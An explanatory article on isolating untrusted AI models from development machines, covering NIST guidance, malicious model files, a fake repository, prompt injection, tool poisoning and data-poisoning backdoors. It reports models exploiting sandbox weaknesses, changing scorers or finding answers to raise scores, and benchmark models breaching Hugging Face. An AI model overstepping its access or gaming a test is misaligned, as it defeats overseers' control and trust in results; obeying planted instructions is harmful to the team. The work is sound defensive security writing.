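# Separating development from testing for AI models of different trust levels

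## Development environments, test environments and trust in a model

Separating development from testing by trust level is a security practice for teams that build software around AI models. A team writes and debugs its code with a small model that it has good reason to think harmless, and runs a larger or unfamiliar model only inside an isolated set of machines. The aim is to lower the chance of a compromise, meaning unauthorised access or changes to a system, its secrets, code or results. The practice draws on guidance on secure software development, the working methods of organisations that evaluate AI models, and failures of test environments in 2026, but has no single founding text. Its oldest part is keeping environments separate, which programmers did long before language models existed.

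### Why software teams keep environments apart

An environment is the set of machines, accounts, data and settings in which software runs. The same program can run in several environments at once. For example, programmers at an online shoe shop first change the checkout page in the development environment, which is their own computers, where a mistake wastes an afternoon at most. When the change seems to work, they copy it to the test environment, a second set of machines that resembles the real shop but holds invented customers and orders, and try to break it there. They copy it to production, the machines that take real customers' payments, only after this testing.

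AWS's *OPS05-BP08 Use multiple environments*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists problems that teams can have without separate environments. One developer overwrites another's changes in a shared workspace. A team tests how much traffic its live system can handle and cuts off its own users. In the worst case listed, a fault has already destroyed data in production, and the team must make the application unavailable to users while it recreates the fault to find the cause, because it has nowhere else to do so.

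AWS recommends giving developers individual spaces with few controls, so that they can experiment, and tightening the controls as code approaches production. The later environments should also share production's configuration, because a test on machines set up differently is weak evidence of how the code will run in production. Under this scheme, the strictness of an environment depends on how finished the code is and how many people a failure would harm.

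### What NIST asks for

Those accidents can all happen without an attacker, but guidance on secure development also considers an intruder who breaks into a poorly guarded development machine and uses it to try to reach something valuable. The main American text of this kind is *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. It divides its advice into practices and each practice into tasks, with examples of how an organisation might carry out each task.

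Task PO.5.1 (PO stands for "Prepare the Organization") is to "separate and protect each environment involved in software development." Several of its ten examples concern the network. An organisation can divide its network into segments, so that an intruder in one environment cannot easily move to another or gain wider permissions. It can also require proof of identity for connections into and out of each environment, and allow only as much internet access as the work requires. Traffic leaving an environment, which engineers call egress, matters a good deal when the software inside is an AI model.

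Another of NIST's examples is to minimise the use of production software and services from within the other environments. A shared service, meaning a system that people or programs can reach from more than one environment, creates a path between those environments. Login servers are shared services, as are package mirrors, which hold an organisation's own copies of public code libraries. NIST also suggests regular audits of trust relationships, its term for which accounts and machines in one environment another will accept. The remaining examples cover stronger logins, limits on human access to the systems that assemble finished programs, continuous logging, watching for newly discovered weaknesses, records that show the controls at work, and a "zero trust" design, in which a machine gains no privileges just for being on the right network.

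All ten are optional. The framework specifies an outcome and lets each organisation choose how to achieve it. This is sensible for a text that has to suit both a bank and a start-up, but it means that two teams can both claim to follow PO.5.1 even if one separates its environments much more strongly than the other.

NIST is revising the framework. It released a public draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on December 17, 2025, and comments closed at the end of January 2026. NIST's slides about the update gave March 31, 2026 as the target for the final text, but its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, dated April 13, 2026, still lists version 1.1 as final. The delay makes little difference to the separation of environments, since the draft leaves PO.5.1 and its ten examples essentially unchanged. The one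 relevant new task, PO.6.1, is for organisations to improve their development environments as threats change and new tools come into use.

### What NIST adds for AI models

NIST published a companion text for AI models, SP 800-218A, in July 2024, and the project page shows no later revision. In that text, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) went through the framework task by task and added what they thought AI models require. One reason for the additions is that language models blur the line between code, which gives instructions, and data, which the code works on. Ordinary security depends on that line, but a language model takes instructions in plain human language, through the same channel as the material it is supposed to work on. Another reason is that some models are too complex for anyone to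 inspect thoroughly. Nobody can read a model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, the way a programmer can read a code library they distrust.

The profile extends the list of environments that need protection to include the one in which a model undergoes training. (The supply-chain framework P-SSCRM does the same in P-SSCRM's *E.3.2 Environmental separation*.) It gives PO.5.1 high priority and adds six recommendations and one consideration. The recommendations are mostly good housekeeping applied to AI:

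- limit and track how much computing each user of a model consumes during development;
- store sensitive data only in approved environments;
- give each component of the training system the fewest permissions it can work with;
- watch training activity, and changes to stored models, continuously;
- configure each environment securely;
- search each environment continuously for passwords and keys that someone has left in readable text.

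The consideration is closest to the practice described here. In it, NIST suggests separating "execution environments", the places where code runs, from each other as far as is feasible. The profile uses "recommendation" for something an organisation should do and "consideration" for something it should consider doing. NIST therefore recommends separating environments in general, but only suggests that organisations consider separating the places where models and code run.

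Weights have their own task, PS.1.3, because anyone who copies the files has the model. Booth and colleagues recommend storing weights separately from the training and testing data and matching the protection to the risk, up to "air-gapped" machines, which have no network connection. Elsewhere in the 2024 profile, they recommend that people and programs access weights only indirectly, and they raise the possibility of barring all human access to them.

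Most of this protects the model from thieves who might copy it, insiders who might tamper with it, and anyone who might poison its training data. The profile gives less space to protecting people's systems from the model, but a new task, PO.5.3, calls for continuous monitoring of how software behaves in development environments, with an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. The profile also advises organisations to scan and thoroughly test any model they acquire before they use it. Thorough testing involves running the model, so an organisation needs somewhere to run a model that it does not yet trust. The profile does not describe such a place in any detail.

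### When the thing under test can act

A faulty checkout page can do damage, but an AI model can also do something close to looking around the machine it is on and choosing its next step.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is a program that gives the model its task, carries out its tool calls and records the result. A tool call is a model's request that the harness run a command or use a service for it. Suppose the task is to fix a small program that adds up prices wrongly. The harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of the available tools, one of which runs commands. The model replies with text in an agreed format that names this tool and gives the command `python test_prices.py`. The harness recognises the format, runs the command and sends the output (two checks passed, one failed) back to the model as more text. The model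 then makes tool calls to read the program, change it and run the same command again. Eventually the harness ends the run and stores a score.

Nothing in that loop limits the model to sensible commands. If the model had issued a command to list every file on the disk, the harness would have run it and returned the list, unless somebody had built in a limit. Each command runs with the harness's permissions, on the machine the harness uses, and can reach whatever that machine can reach. Evaluators therefore send the commands to a sandbox, an isolated place to run code, with limits on what that code can read, change and contact. The strength of those limits varies widely between sandboxes.

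The word "sandbox" can be confusing because it refers to two different kinds of environment. AWS advises teams to give developers a sandbox with minimal controls, where they can experiment with little risk because nothing valuable is nearby. In AI testing, the sandbox is the environment with the strictest controls. Both are meant to contain the effects of what happens inside, but AI testing uses a sandbox to restrict a program rather than to give people more freedom.

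In the shoe shop, the separation protects production from half-finished work, and the test environment can have fairly relaxed controls. But a model that can issue commands could cause harm from the test environment, so other machines, including the developers' own, need protection from it. The team then has to decide what should run where based on how far it trusts the model, as well as how mature the code is.

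A model's trust level is how much access a team is willing to give it, judged on its origin, abilities and record. The two main cases are known-safe models and unknown models. A known-safe model is one that a team has judged, for a stated use, too weak and too well examined to do serious harm. The judgement can be wrong, and it covers only the stated use. For example, a model that is harmless when it fills in test answers may not be harmless when it has access to a company's servers. An unknown model is one whose origin, abilities or behaviour nobody has examined enough to trust it. Most unknown models probably behave well, but the team has no good way of telling in advance which do.

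Trust in the model and maturity of the code can vary independently, and the ordinary rule accounts only for maturity. It puts new things in the least restricted environment because they need experimentation. A developer who tries out a newly released model on a laptop is following this rule. Once trust is considered, though, newness is a reason for tighter control. An unknown model with unfinished code is the pairing to avoid, because a harness under repair may well have faults in the part that is supposed to limit what the model can do.

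### A team of five

For example, five people might write a test of coding ability that consists of programming tasks, a harness that presents them, and a scorer that marks the answers. They would debug it in 2,000 runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, where a run is one attempt by a model at one task. They would then do 300 runs with a newly released 400-billion-parameter model, which they know little about beyond its developer's announcement.

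A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights, commonly stored in two bytes. At that size, the small model takes up about 6 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. The large one takes up about 800 gigabytes and needs a server with many processors. The team can host the large model itself or send requests to a company that hosts it. Either way, the harness carries out the tool calls on machines the team is responsible for.

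The word "test" has two meanings here. The shoe shop's testers examine code, while this team uses its code to examine the large model. The 2,000 debugging runs use a small model to check that the harness works, and how well that model programs doesn't matter. Those runs belong in the development environment, among the team's laptops, accounts and code. The 300 later runs are for scoring the large model, and the code should hardly change during them. They belong in the test environment, on separate machines with separate accounts. The team therefore completes 87 per cent of the 2,300 runs before the large, unknown model issues any commands.

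The glossary of NIST's AI profile offers a rough first way to sort the two models. In it, Booth and colleagues reserve the term "dual-use foundation model" for models with at least tens of billions of parameters that also perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The small model has far too few parameters to qualify, while the large one has enough, but the team doesn't know whether it meets the rest of the definition. Falling outside the definition doesn't make the small model safe for every use, so its place in the development environment still depends on the team's own judgement.

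The two models are almost interchangeable in the harness. Switching between them can take a one-line change in a settings file, so nothing in the code prevents a developer from starting the 300 runs on the laptop used for the other 2,000.

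## How a model can compromise the system it runs on

If a developer on the team of five started the 300 runs on a laptop, the model could compromise the laptop in four ways. Its files could run code as soon as someone opened them. It could do damage through its tool calls. It could follow instructions that a stranger had planted in a web page or data file. Or it could write code or results that people and other programs later trusted. Infected files and planted instructions are dangerous with a model of any size, so using a small model does little by itself to protect the team from them.

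### The model's files

Loading a downloaded model can run code on the computer. Most of a model is billions of numbers, but a program has to read them from disk and rebuild the model in memory, and some file formats do this by running code. The best known is pickle, the built-in way of saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of small instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild the saved object. Most of these do routine jobs, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but others can fetch and call almost any Python function on the computer, including functions that run operating-system commands. Whoever made the file can therefore choose what the computer that loads it runs. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, warns users of this in its help page *Pickle Scanning* and suggests that they load models only from people and organisations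 they trust.

The code runs with the permissions of the person who opened the file, before the model receives any task. On a laptop, it can steal anything that person can read, such as source code, saved passwords and keys to cloud accounts. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the machine. A sandbox for tool calls doesn't protect the machine that loads the model's weights, because loading a model isn't a tool call.

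Pickle seems to be in decline, though how far depends on which models one counts. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 44.9 per cent of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (online folders that hold models' files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3 per cent, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from older repositories, which often keep a pickle copy for old software even after adding a safer one. This matters when a team picks a model for development, because a small model that people have examined for years is more likely to come from an older repository.

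One defence is a restricted loader, which calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a leading library for building models, has used one by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4 per cent) had at least one model that needed a function the loader blocks. Some libraries switch the restriction off to get around this, which removes the protection for everyone who loads models through them.

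Scanners, which inspect a file before anyone opens it, can flag harmless files and miss malicious ones. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless files, and Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Both teams offer better tools. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in its test set and loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones, while DITTO caught all 92 in its set and raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of harmless files. These are good results, but each team assembled its own test files, and attackers can study a scanner once it is public.

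Loading a model can also run code that sits openly beside the weights. A model with a new internal design may come with Python files that describe how to apply its weights, because the standard libraries don't yet support the design. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, downloads these files and runs them with the user's full permissions if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. A newly released model with an unusual design is more likely than most to include it.

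Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways harmful code can reach a user. An attacker can publish an altered copy of a good model, take over a trusted author's account, or tamper with the files before the user downloads them, for instance on a mirror. A hijacked account or a tampered mirror can harm even a team that chose a reputable model and typed its name correctly.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to keep code out of model files. A safetensors file consists of a header of at most 100 megabytes and the blocks of numbers that the header describes. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the format is now the default on Hugging Face's site. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, an outside audit commissioned by Hugging Face and two partners found no critical flaw that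 would let a file run code. However, the auditors' report, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), lists such a flaw in the tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. A converter has to open the original file, so a team should convert unfamiliar pickle files on an isolated machine.

PyTorch's *Safetensors* page says that loading a safetensors file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine." This is true of the format, but the software that uses the file's contents can have flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found three libraries, published by Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA, that would run code hidden in a model's settings. Two of them worked only with safetensors files, and one of those two could run code hidden in the file's header. The developers fixed all three libraries, and as of December 2025 Palo Alto Networks had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

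Transformers has had similar flaws. Pluto Security reported in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* that one malicious field in a model's settings file could run code even with `trust_remote_code` switched off. The flaw affected releases from August 2025 until a fix in March 2026, on machines that also had the kernels add-on package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in version 5.2.0 that let a model's settings override the user's refusal to run its code. Safetensors removes the most common danger, but a team still has good reason to keep Transformers up to date and to load unfamiliar models where they can't reach anything valuable.

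### The false Privacy Filter

An attacker doesn't need an unsafe file format if people will run a harmful program themselves. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that it has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. A team might put such a small, useful model on its development machines.

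About two weeks later, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an imitation of OpenAI's model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation copied OpenAI's description almost exactly, but its instructions asked users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords and login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts and credentials for remote servers. On Linux and macOS, the script failed silently.

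The attack did not use the weights or any loading option, so allowing only safetensors files would not have stopped it. The repository's popularity was not a reliable sign of safety either. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considered these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fitted one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many real people ran the script. It found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, several of them named after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

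Hugging Face removed the imitation. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and to replace every password and key stored there. It warned that stolen login cookies may let a thief into an account without a password or a second proof of identity. On a developer's laptop, the theft could expose dozens of accounts, but a test machine that holds no credentials only needs wiping.

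### The model's actions

A running model can do harm with ordinary tool calls, which run with the harness's permissions. For example, if the harness runs under a developer's account and the disk fills up, the model might make space by deleting a folder that looks old but holds last week's results. It could also overwrite a shared file, send data to an outside service, or use a cloud key left in a settings file.

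Most measurements of such accidents come from coding agents, models that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers on the systems that carry out agents' commands. In one of those papers, researchers gave four agent products harmless tasks in about 7,500 runs and counted actions that nobody had requested. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate was 0.0 per cent when the prompt included a sentence about what the agent had authority to do, and 17.1 per cent when it did not. Rashidi points out that the agent had permission for all of these actions, so a permission check would have let them through. Although the added sentence made a large difference in this experiment, a sentence in a prompt is a weak security measure.

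Other accidents come from timing, as when a file or web page changes after an agent checks it and the agent acts on the old version. Rashidi reports that researchers who built 66 tasks around this problem combined three countermeasures and reduced its frequency only from 12 to 8 per cent of runs.

A model may also do damage because doing so helps it finish its task. In a test, the task is usually to get a high score, and there may be quicker ways to get one than solving the problem, such as finding the answers or changing the scorer. In July 2026, models OpenAI was running on a benchmark broke into Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*.

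How far such actions can go depends heavily on the model's ability. The team's 3-billion-parameter model can issue a delete command as easily as the large one, and may well have worse judgement about when to do so. But it is much less likely to find a forgotten key, work out what it gives access to and use it over twenty steps without losing track. SandboxEscapeBench deliberately leaves known weaknesses in a sandbox, and Rashidi reports that capable frontier models could find and exploit them.

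A list of forbidden commands is a poor defence against either model. Rashidi describes a study that tested 1,709 such lists from the code-sharing site GitHub and found between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Asking a person to approve each step is burdensome. A review of 290 public reports of misuse, across 13 agent frameworks, found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. A team can let a model work freely at much lower risk on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable.

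### Text the model reads

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in someone else's code. It works even on a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas poisoned training data affects the weights before anyone downloads them.

For example, the team might ask the large model to update a program using a code library's documentation. Somebody has added an instruction to the documentation for AI assistants to send their settings files to an outside address. The harness passes the documentation to the model with the team's request. If the model follows the added instruction, it makes a normal-looking tool call and the harness carries it out. The team can lose anything the tools can reach, as it can through the model's own mistakes, but here an outsider has chosen the target.

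Injection exploits the blurred line between instructions and data noted in NIST's AI profile. Rashidi traces several kinds of attack to this defect, explaining that nothing in a model's design separates the user's request, which the model should obey, from a web page or a tool's output, which it should treat only as data.

Even a tool's description can contain an injection. Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, in which each tool comes with a description for the model to read. In the largest study of this kind in Rashidi's survey, researchers examined 1,899 open-source servers that offer such tools and found signs of "tool poisoning", or harmful instructions in a tool's description, in 5.5 per cent of them. Other researchers tested seven prominent programs that connect to such servers and found that most had no automatic check for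 tool poisoning.

Sometimes the planted material attacks the harness, and then the model hardly matters. Rashidi confirmed two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, that put people at risk when they opened an untrusted project, and using a weaker model would not have prevented either. One could let the project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. The other could leak data at the same stage, including the keys that give access to Anthropic's models.

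Using a small model gives little protection from prompt injection because the attacker supplies the plan and the model only has to follow it. Following it requires a correct tool call, which the team's small model must be able to make anyway to be useful for debugging the harness. Controlling the text the model reads gives more protection. If the five people write all the debugging tasks themselves, the small model reads nothing from strangers. They lose this protection as soon as a task includes live web pages or other people's code.

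Rashidi describes a monitoring system that stopped 94.3 per cent of otherwise successful injections in two benchmarks and allowed 95.1 per cent of legitimate runs. This is useful, but an attacker who can try many times could still succeed. Another system checks each tool call against a strict policy, and its developers report that it cut attackers' success from 74.6 per cent to zero. They assume that nobody has compromised the checking system. Rashidi also objects that researchers who study access control, including these developers, measure success against attacks they devised themselves.

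### What the model writes

Harm from a model's output comes later, often on a different machine. After the 300 runs, a developer might copy the results file from the test machine to a laptop to make a chart. If the harness saves its results as pickle, and the model's commands could write to that folder, opening the file could run code on the laptop with the developer's permissions, even if the sandbox worked perfectly during the runs. A plain table of numbers is safer to open, but the numbers can be false if the model was able to change them, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

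Code is the most obvious thing that people take from a model and trust. SecureVibeBench, another test in Rashidi's survey, has 105 programming tasks based on real security flaws in 41 open-source projects. It tested five coding agents with five language models, and the best combination wrote code that was both correct and secure only 23.8 per cent of the time. RedCode's tests of 19 models suggest that agents are also poor at spotting flaws in code, since they rejected risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs.

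The danger from output therefore depends only partly on ability. Weak models also make careless mistakes, and may make more of them, but reviewers have a fair chance of finding these. It takes more skill to hide a flaw, or to write a log entry that persuades a tired engineer to loosen a setting. A developer reading the small model's output is mostly looking for mistakes, but the team can't rule out that the large model's output is deliberately misleading.

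### Using a model through a provider

If the team uses the large model through a hosting provider, the weights, settings files and loading code stay on the provider's machines, so the provider takes the risk of opening them instead of the team. The team still has to install software for sending requests, which carries the same risk as any other code library.

The other dangers remain. A hosted model can delete a folder, follow a planted instruction or write insecure code just as a local one can, because the harness still carries out its tool calls in the team's environment. Hosting also adds some risks. The test environment needs a connection to the provider, so the team can't cut it off from the network completely, and everything the model reads is sent to the provider. The harness also needs an access key, which is one more credential that could leak. One of the Claude Code flaws leaked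 keys of this kind.

The table compares the four routes for the team's two models.

| Route | Small known-safe model | Large unknown model | Does a provider's interface remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's files | Full danger if the files are bad, and on the laptops that hold the team's credentials | Full danger if the files are bad; a new design is more likely to need its own code at loading | Yes |
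| Its actions | Mostly clumsy accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder | Accidents, and possibly long chains of steps that find and use keys or weaknesses | No |
| Text it reads | Can follow planted instructions; low risk while the team writes all the tasks | Can follow planted instructions; higher risk with web pages or outside code in the tasks | No |
| What it writes | Careless flaws, which a review may catch | Careless flaws, and possibly hidden flaws or false results | No |

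## Deciding which models are safe enough to develop with

The team of five needs evidence before it treats its 3-billion-parameter model as known-safe. It can check where the files came from, whether the model fails at the tasks it would need to do to cause harm, and how the model has behaved over many runs. A model's size is only a rough guide to what it can do and doesn't show where it came from or how it has behaved, though people often use size as a shortcut.

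### Origin

Checking a model's origin means finding out who published it and whether the team's copy matches the published files. The safest way to find the right repository is to follow a link from the developer's own website. This would have protected people from the fake Privacy Filter, which was hosted under an account named Open-OSS instead of OpenAI's.

The team can check the files with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file's contents. If someone changes a single number in the 6-gigabyte weights file, the hash changes completely. The team compares the hash of its copy with the one the publisher lists, then records it so that it can detect whether somebody later swaps the file on a laptop or a mirror. The comparison is weaker if the publisher lists the hash on the same page as the file, because an attacker who takes over the account can replace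 both.

A digital signature protects against a thief who controls the account but doesn't have the publisher's secret key. The publisher uses that key to make the signature from the hash, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Without the secret key, the thief can't produce a valid signature for altered files. Neither the hash nor the signature covers the compressed copies of popular models that other people make for smaller machines, so if the team downloads one of those, it has to trust whoever made it.

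These checks can confirm that the files arrived intact from a known publisher, but not what the model learned in training. Even an honest publisher may not know that, since much of the training text comes from the public web.

### Ability

One reason to consider a model safe enough is that it fails at the tasks it would have to do to cause serious harm. The team lists these tasks for the environment where the model will run, then tests the model on them. On a developer's laptop, one task might be finding and using a forgotten access key, which the team can test safely with a fake key and a fake service.

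It will probably have to do this testing itself. *AgentFloor* (2026), which measures how well small models use tools, notes that technical reports on small models rarely include tests of agent work. They do include exam-style scores, but these can mislead. In an August 2025 table by the research group Epoch AI, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in October 2024, scored 60.0 per cent. On the broader MMLU-Pro exam, however, Hunyuan-4B scored 52 per cent and Claude scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

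The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities with both short and long tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short security tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. One of the long tests has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. A small team can also use both short and long tests, with much easier tasks.

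A model can fail such a test for several reasons. AISI points out that a model that stalls in a long attack may lack the security skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going. The reason matters because a better harness can make up for some weaknesses. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) sorts agents' failures into tool use, knowledge, instruction-following, long context and planning, and adapts the harness to a particular model's failures so that a smaller model can do the job. A team that tests its model in a crude harness may therefore underestimate what the model could do in a better one.

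A model's refusal to do a task is also poor evidence that it can't do it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. If a model refuses a task, a team should treat that ability as untested.

The number of attempts also matters. A model that completes a harmful sequence once in 50 tries, on average, has about an 82 per cent chance of failing its first ten tries. If the same opportunity came up in each of the team's 2,000 debugging runs, the model would succeed about 40 times.

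### Record

A model's record is what people have seen it do. The team runs the model many times, reads the logs and counts actions that nobody requested. Download figures can't replace this record, even when they are genuine, because the team can't learn from them what happened on other users' machines.

Observing no misbehaviour over many runs gives an upper bound on how often the model is likely to misbehave. If it misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 2,000 runs without misbehaviour, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.15 per cent. A model with a rate just below that would still misbehave in about three of the next 2,000 runs on average.

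The calculation assumes that later runs resemble the earlier ones and that the team would notice misbehaviour in the logs. It can't account for the model behaving differently in a situation that never came up, such as a task with web access. It also applies only to the model the team observed. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, which makes its earlier record less useful. Open weights avoid this problem because, as AISI notes, a provider can't change them once they are in use.

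The team has to collect the first part of the record before it has any reason to trust the model, so those runs belong in the test environment. A small model starts there as an unknown, like any other model.

### Is a small model a safe model?

In an early online discussion of charts showing that worrying tendencies grew with model size, one participant suggested that it might be relatively safe to widely deploy models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and fewer than 250 steps of training that rewards answers people prefer. The participant's reason was that most of the alarming trends seemed to start at around 10 billion parameters.

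Another participant replied that people should judge a model by what they could observe about it, especially its beliefs, rather than by either number. They added that a huge model without dangerous beliefs could be safe. This is a better principle, but it depends on tools for examining a model's internal workings. A five-person team has no dependable way to read a model's beliefs, so it has to observe the model's behaviour instead.

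The argument for using size as a criterion for trust is that a model unable to complete long tasks couldn't complete a long attack either. Even a low error rate adds up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 82 per cent.

Measurements partly support this. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) measured how often models completed progressively longer tasks. In tasks that involve acting in a physical setting, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93 per cent at the shortest length to 7 per cent at the longest, and Claude 4's fell from 96 to 4 per cent. Those were large companies' models from 2025, and small models usually have more trouble. *AgenticQwen* (2026) presents small models that use tools well, but reports that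 deep searches need more text than its 8- and 30-billion-parameter models can take in. According to *Herding CATs* (2026), models below 3 billion parameters sometimes chose the right tool but couldn't reliably fill in its details or put several operations in order.

The same study also has some of the best evidence against using size to decide which models are safe enough. Three models with 4 billion parameters passed 30, 67 and 84 of its 115 tests, and small models trained in tool use beat a 27-billion-parameter model without that training. The team's model is at the bottom of this size range, where a difference in training could determine whether it can string commands together.

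Being small also does little to protect a model from planted instructions. An attacker can put these in a web page, and can also plant harmful behaviour in the model during training.

### The 250 poisoned documents

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the model reads a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text.

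Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document combined ordinary text, the trigger and gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

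Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 succeeded at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. Every model with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended training with an increase above 200. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

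Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of experiment. They trained a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. This second attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The study is strong evidence that small models have no special protection from poisoning, and that large ones have less than people thought. It is weaker evidence about real attacks on developers. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether any backdoor from the first stage of training survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor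 into an assistant.

The amount of training data is another limitation. The study mostly used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal, and never more than twice that. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open models have used 20 times that ratio. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model would learn from 1.2 trillion tokens, over four times as many as the largest model in the study. The results suggest that the extra clean text wouldn't help much, but the experiments didn't test that much data.

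Later results on post-training are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected examples. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse requests (2 per cent) made the attack work more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then switched the backdoor off.

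*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) is more worrying for a team that lets a model issue commands. Its researchers planted a harmful command during pretraining, then gave the models clean post-training that included preference training. The backdoor survived in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when the poisoned documents were written one way, but it was much weaker when they were written another way. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the trigger worked every time. They also suspect that such backdoors survive post-training better in larger models, which slightly supports using size as a criterion.

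The poisoned models were hard to tell from clean ones. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3. After post-training, the harmful command appeared in 0.0 per cent of answers to ordinary requests for commands, and in at most 0.06 per cent of answers to a separate set of prompts without the trigger. Even at that higher rate, a team that observed 2,000 answers would have about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing the command. So a model with this kind of backdoor could come from an honest publisher, fail every test of its ability to carry out long attacks, and have no record of misbehaviour.

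### Why a size limit goes out of date

The number of parameters needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year, or about 36 over two years. Developers can use part of that saving to make a smaller model.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that its 3-billion-parameter model, the size the team wants, beats the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a range of tests of tool use, office work and coding. The model has a looped design, which passes text through the same layers more than once and so does more computation with each parameter. Outsiders may reasonably doubt the developers' scores, but a team that approved "any 3B model" in 2024 would be allowing this one onto its laptops without further checks.

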